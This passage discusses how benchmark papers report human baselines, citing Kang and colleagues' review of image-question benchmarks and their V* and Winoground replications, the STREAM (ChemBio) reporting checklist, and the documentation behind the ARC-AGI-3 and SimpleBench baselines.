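Readers can discuss the flaws in the SimpleBench and ARC-AGI baselines only because the makers published the details, which is unusual. Of the 101 papers on image-question benchmarks that Kang and colleagues reviewed, 49 included a human baseline, 47 reported human accuracy, and only about 19 reported both human accuracy and the number of participants. One paper reported a time limit, and another reported the screen resolution.

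Missing details about how a human baseline was collected can matter a lot. The published human score on V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, with two options per question and unlimited time. They saw the pictures at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, which probably explains most of the difference. On Winoground, where the visual details are larger, their participants came within 2 points of the published 89.5%. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation. The original studies may have been well run, and their human scores only had to show that the questions were solvable.

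A model that gets 80% on V* is either far below people or far above them, and a reader who sees only the published figure can't tell that the second is possible. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, showing people the question before the image, and letting them zoom when the answer depends on detail. They also recommend reporting the viewing time, the image size, the number of participants per question and how much the participants agreed.

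*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns the same concern into a checklist for AI developers, drafted in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It was partly a response to model reports that described a system as "above human average" without making clear which humans. A developer that uses a human baseline should describe the participants and how they were recruited, give statistics on their performance, explain how their test differed from the model's, and describe how it elicited their performance. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of comparison. The drafters think many of the items would also suit tests outside chemistry and biology.

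ARC Prize's account of ARC-AGI-3 meets most of these requirements. It covers recruitment, pay, session length, instructions and the result of every public game, and readers can work out the 42% only because of that. SimpleBench gives the number of people, their background and their instructions, but its main page shows only the average and the best score. With all nine individual scores, readers could estimate how much people differ instead of relying on the 6-point guess, and see how many of the nine each model beat.
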